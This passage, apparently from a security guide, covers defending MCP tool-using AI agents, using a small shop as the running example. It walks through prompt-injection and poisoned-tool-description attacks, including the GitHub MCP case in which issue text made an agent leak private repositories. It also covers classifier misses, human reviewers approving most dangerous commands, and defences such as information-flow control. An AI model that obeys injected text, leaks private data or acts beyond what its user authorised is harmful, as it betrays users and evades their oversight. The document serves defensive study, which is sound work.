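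The shop also has no control over this defence. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and eight of the 18 model names in the test did not identify a fixed version. The shop should repeat a few harmless steering tests whenever it changes models, and occasionally between changes.

#### Giving each server its own context

Iqbal and colleagues' proposal for separating ChatGPT plug-ins addresses shadowing more directly. Iqbal, Kohno, Roesner and two other researchers later developed it into IsolateGPT. A central part receives the user's request and chooses an application. A separate model instance then works with that application without seeing the others' descriptions. Applications that need to cooperate exchange messages through the central part, which can ask the user for permission.

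In the shop, the instance that writes emails would see the mail server's descriptions and the customer's question, but not the file server's rule about recipients. The file server could then influence an email only through data that the host allowed to reach that instance.

This separation makes the agent slower and less flexible, because a task that uses three servers may need several model instances, each of which sees only part of the task. Free text is the hardest to handle, because a whole document passed between instances can contain an instruction.

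Even with separate contexts, a poisoned mail server could steer the instance that uses it, and an inaccurate description would still mislead that instance. The central part needs some information about each application to choose between them, so a developer could still exaggerate a tool's usefulness. The shop could prevent this by writing the short summaries that the central part reads.

### What confinement still limits

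Whether the shop's other limits contain a steered agent depends on which action the agent takes.

| Action a description leads to | Limit that can stop it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The file server reads a private login key | The folders the server can open | Reading anything in the permitted folders |
| The web server sends data to an unknown site | The list of permitted addresses | Sending data through a permitted service |
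| The agent passes a customer's record to a malicious server | For a local server, blocking its network access | A remote server keeps the data |
| The agent changes an order | Database rights that allow one change at a time | A wrong but valid address on that order |
| The agent emails the wrong person | A mail service that accepts only the customer's recorded address | Misleading text sent to the right customer |
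| The agent prefers one supplier's tool | None, if both tools are permitted | Biased recommendations or unnecessary costs |

In the first row, the limit has to apply to the server that reads the file. Confining only the malicious server would not help if its description made the agent use a different file server with wider access. Every connected server therefore needs its own limits, even one from a trusted developer.

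A sandbox is weakest against attacks that change values. These attacks succeeded most often in MCPTox and also got past AgentBox. Another system can catch such a change only if it has the correct value. The mail service can check a recipient against the customer's record because the address is stored outside the conversation, but it can't check in a similar way whether the agent recommended the best product.

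### Signs of steering in call logs

A poisoned tool's description can steer the agent even if the tool is never called, so a log has to cover every server and include the complete arguments of each call. It should also record which descriptions were in the model's context at the time. Shaikh and Montaruli found that several frameworks replaced tool names with coded values in their transcripts, so the researchers had to check the malicious server's own log to avoid missing attacks. The shop's host should record each tool's original name and server.

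| Sign in the log | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| A recipient, amount or address differs from the user's request | The customer corrected it in a later message |
| A call contains an argument the task did not need, or much more text than usual | The tool requires a full account of the case |
| The agent reads the same file before unrelated tasks | The file holds settings that all the tasks use |
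| The agent always chooses one of two similar tools | That tool gives better results |
| The agent's summary leaves out a call it made | The call was a routine lookup |

One odd call is weak evidence of steering, since agents also make mistakes on their own. A pattern that begins when the shop connects a new server, or when a description changes, is stronger evidence. On its test system, the shop can repeat the same request several times with the suspect server connected and several times without it. If the emails go to the wrong address only when the file server is connected, its text is the likely cause, even if the agent never called any of its tools.

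## Approving tool calls and restricting combinations of servers

The shop can learn from a log that an email went to the wrong person, but only after the email has been sent. Before a call runs, the host can allow it, ask a person about it or refuse it.

### Running, asking or refusing

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a host that makes this decision in three steps.

1. It runs a call at once if the tool cannot change anything, as with a text search, or if the user has set a rule that allows it.
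2. It runs edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later and undo them.
3. It sends everything else, including calls to outside tools, to a classifier, a model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

If the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the host prompts the user.

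The shop could write simpler rules for its own agent.

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the orders of the customer who wrote | Run | The login reaches only her rows |
| Email her at her recorded address | Run | She may see her own data |
| Change her delivery address | Ask | A wrong address sends her parcel to a stranger |
| Email a customer's record to anyone else | Refuse | The task never requires it |

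The last rule refuses instead of asking because a tired support worker might approve the request.

### What tool annotations tell the host

To write such rules for many tools, a host has to know what each tool does. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four behavioural annotations to a tool. Model Context Protocol lists their defaults and gives examples of how a host might use them.

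| Annotation | What it states | Default if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the result for untrusted text |

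Under the defaults, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and contacts outsiders. Hosts vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

The protocol's designers disagreed about how much clients should rely on such labels, since a malicious server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

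A strong argument for Hosmer's position is that the defaults already assume the worst, so an annotation can only make a host that follows the defaults less careful. If such a host ignores an untrusted server's annotations, it becomes less convenient to use but no less safe. The maintainers agree that annotations don't enforce anything, and say that anyone who needs a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox.

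A tool correctly labelled read-only can still leak data. For example, a tool that fetches pages from a courier's website changes nothing, but it can reveal a customer's details in the URLs it requests. A host that skips confirmation for all read-only tools would send those requests without asking the user.

In March 2026, according to the maintainers, no MCP client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to consider more kinds of annotation, including labels on a tool's results. A result label could distinguish a colleague's message from a stranger's when the same tool returns both.

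### What a high approval rate proves

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, gave the figure as 97%.

These approval rates alone do not show that people approve dangerous calls, because most calls are harmless. Suppose ten of 1,000 calls are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those ten and approves 99%. A careless reviewer who refuses 70 harmless calls but none of the dangerous ones approves 93%. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which calls were dangerous.

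Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

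The testers had less to lose in a test environment than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But the gap is very large, and adding human review to the classifier would have caught only six more commands, for a total of 943.

Approval prompts also lead people to grant broad exceptions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Phone users had similar trouble with Android's install-time warnings.

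*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends testing reviewers with wrong proposals, which the system blocks even if the reviewer approves them. The shop could occasionally show its support worker a refund addressed to the wrong customer and see whether she notices.

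### Asking less often

The host can reduce approval prompts by making more calls safe to run. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code cut these prompts by 84%. The host can also run low-risk actions automatically and ask the user only about high-risk ones, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls risk-adaptive approval.

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with the classifier. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so hostile text in a result or a persuasive explanation from the agent can't directly influence its decision.

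In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permitting more than it did. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

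Auto mode did better against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so most of the resistance came from the models. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch a harmful step that looks like a package's ordinary set-up instructions.

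If the shop's host passed a customer's email to the agent as a user message, such a classifier could also treat an attacker's text as the support worker's authorisation. The host would have to mark the email as outside content.

### Showing the consequences of a call

A person can review a call properly only if the approval prompt contains the relevant facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. Injected text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right because the violation lies in an earlier step.

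The researchers showed 80 volunteers such requests in one of four formats. Each person judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
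| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, stating the consequence lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with showing the full log, with a plausible range from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. With the best format, people still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although they knew that reviewing requests was their only task.

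### Why risk belongs to the session

In the auditor example, no single call was forbidden. Similarly, a combination of servers can be unsafe even if each server is safe on its own. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together are enough for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The supplier's price list could lead the agent to send out customer records only because all three were present, although every server was sound.

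The shop can mark which properties each of its servers has. This table applies if the shop has disconnected the file server from the network and outsiders cannot see what the agent writes to the database.

| Server | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Yes, orders and addresses | Yes, fields that customers fill in | No |
| Files | Yes, returns forms | Yes, suppliers' price lists | No |
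| Web and mail | No, it cannot read the mailbox | Yes, web pages | Yes, emails and page requests |

The shop can then check each pair.

| Servers in one session | Missing property | Could injected text cause theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Database and files | A way to send data out | No, though it could still spoil an order or a form |
| Database with web and mail | None | Yes |
| Files with web and mail | None | Yes |

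The web and mail server is fairly safe on its own, because it has no private data to send. It becomes dangerous when the support worker also connects either of the other servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that users can now make such connections themselves, without an engineer who might notice the danger.

A customer's email is also untrusted, so a session that answers one contains untrusted content before the agent calls any server. The agent also needs the customer's order, which is private data, and a way to reply, which can send data out. The shop can't remove any of the three properties, but it can limit them. If the database shows the agent only this customer's rows and the mail service sends only to her recorded address, text in her email can at most make the agent send her own data to her. The web tool still needs its own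 limits.

### The GitHub server case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that GitHub's server, like Supabase's, can supply all three properties by itself. The user in the demonstration had connected the server to Claude Desktop and owned one public code repository and several private ones. Anyone could post an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository.

When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, text in one of them led the agent to read the private repositories. The agent then copied what it found into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked information included the user's salary and plans to move to another continent.

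Invariant Labs found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Invariant Labs proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. That would have prevented this leak, but it would also stop a developer from asking the agent to compare two projects. A login token limited to the public repository would also have prevented the leak.

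In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning its server's calls on public repositories for secrets such as login credentials. This can stop a stolen password from leaking, but not a salary or a travel plan, because those do not look like credentials.

### Blocking the way out

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three properties to restrict without making an agent much less useful. A host can require approval for anything the agent sends out after reading untrusted content. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, instead restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests. This restriction does not depend on a model recognising an attack, but injected text can still make an answer wrong.

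A rule meant to stop an agent from leaking private data has to cover every channel through which the data could leave. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. This prevented Claude from putting private data into an address it had written itself, but a researcher showed that a hostile site could still learn the user's name and employer from the sequence of links Claude chose. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

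### Tracking where data came from

A rule that blocks every outgoing call after the agent has read untrusted content would stop the shop from answering any email. Information-flow control is more selective because it restricts calls based on where data came from and who may see it.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists its permitted readers. If the agent combines data x and y, the result is untrusted if either source is, and its readers are those who may read both:

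readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The host checks the labels before a call that sends data out. It allows the call if only trusted data influenced the decision, or if every recipient is a permitted reader. Other consequential actions, such as changing a record, require trusted data.

Suppose a customer, Anna, emails the shop about her parcel. Her order has the readers {shop, Anna}, and the courier's page is public, so a reply based on both has the readers {shop, Anna}. The host can send it to Anna even though her email is untrusted. If text in the email also leads the agent to read Ben's order, the readers become {shop, Anna} ∩ {shop, Ben} = {shop}. The host then won't email the reply to either customer without approval.

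Once the agent has read untrusted text, everything it does counts as untrusted too. To avoid this, FIDES can keep the text in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without reading it. A second model without tools can read the text and return a restricted answer, such as a choice from a fixed list. CaMeL, an earlier system, uses similar variables. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on tool results, whereas FIDES lets the main model open a variable and accept tighter limits afterwards.

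With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. But FIDES, CaMeL and their 2026 successor Prudentia all rely on the tools and their descriptions being trustworthy, so the shop would have to check for poisoned descriptions separately.

In 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. With this default, a developer who forgets one label could leave a gap in the protection. MCP's annotations have the opposite default.

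### The cost in useful work

The main objection to these rules is that they stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES and CaMeL reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. The shop would also be affected, because Anna's request to change her delivery address comes from an untrusted email and the host would need approval for the change.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair. Earlier studies made the protected agents work without approvals but let the unprotected agents do anything. In practice, many agents ask a person for approval before each consequential action. When they counted only tasks completed without approval, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini model finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

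Prudentia improves on FIDES by giving the model the rules so that it can take them into account when planning. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once rather than approve ten calls. The user has to read the email carefully, because vouching for it by mistake lets all ten calls through. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the test, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but its completion rate was slightly lower, at 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

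*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar rules to an agent's shell commands. It monitors which files and sites each command uses, and holds back the command's file changes until the rules or a person allow them. The paper compares Flowsh with an unrestricted agent on 17 office tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. In the runs with an approver, each system requested approval for every action it could not show to be safe.

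| Tasks | System | Completed with an approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed without an approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Unrestricted | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% |
| Office | Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench | Unrestricted | 77.5% | 9.7 | 77.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Flowsh | 67.8% | 0.4 | 61.8% |

Without an approver, all 51 attacks on the unrestricted agent succeeded, and all 40 attacks on Flowsh failed. The test was severe because the researchers assumed that an attacker took full control of the model as soon as it read the hostile text.

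Flowsh lost no office tasks that used only trusted data or only public data. On tasks that needed both untrusted and private data, as most of the shop's do, Flowsh completed 6 of 27 runs without an approver and 21 of 27 with one. The rules can therefore reduce the number of approvals the support worker has to give, but the shop still needs her.

The approver in these runs also never made a mistake, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study. Flowsh might help a real reviewer, because in 39 of 45 attacks its first approval request concerned the attack itself, before harmless requests could tire her. Kim and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people make better decisions with the information Flowsh provides.

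A second objection, made in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), is that tracking data makes agents too slow for applications that need quick replies. Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer per completed task and used 17% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The shop could probably accept that delay when answering email.

### One policy for all servers

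Enforcing rules about combinations of servers requires access to every server's calls. The mail server cannot detect that the database server has just returned Ben's order, but the host can, as can a gateway like Docker's, which sits between hosts and servers. Errico and colleagues recommend that organisations enforce their rules at a single gateway so that they do not have to configure every host and server separately.

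A gateway can enforce a rule only on calls that pass through it. If the host has a built-in web tool, the agent could read a customer's record through the gateway and send it out through the web tool. The shop would have to turn that tool off or apply the same rule to it.

The gateway must also track which calls belong to the same conversation. MCP no longer has sessions, so the host would need to attach its own identifier to each call. Otherwise the gateway might block a reply to Anna because the agent had read Ben's order in another conversation, or fail to connect two steps of the same theft.

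Having the gateway record whose data has entered a conversation is safer than searching outgoing messages for copied text, which misses anything the model has summarised or reworded. For example, once the agent has read one customer's order while answering another, the gateway can hold every further email in that conversation for approval, whatever the email appears to contain.
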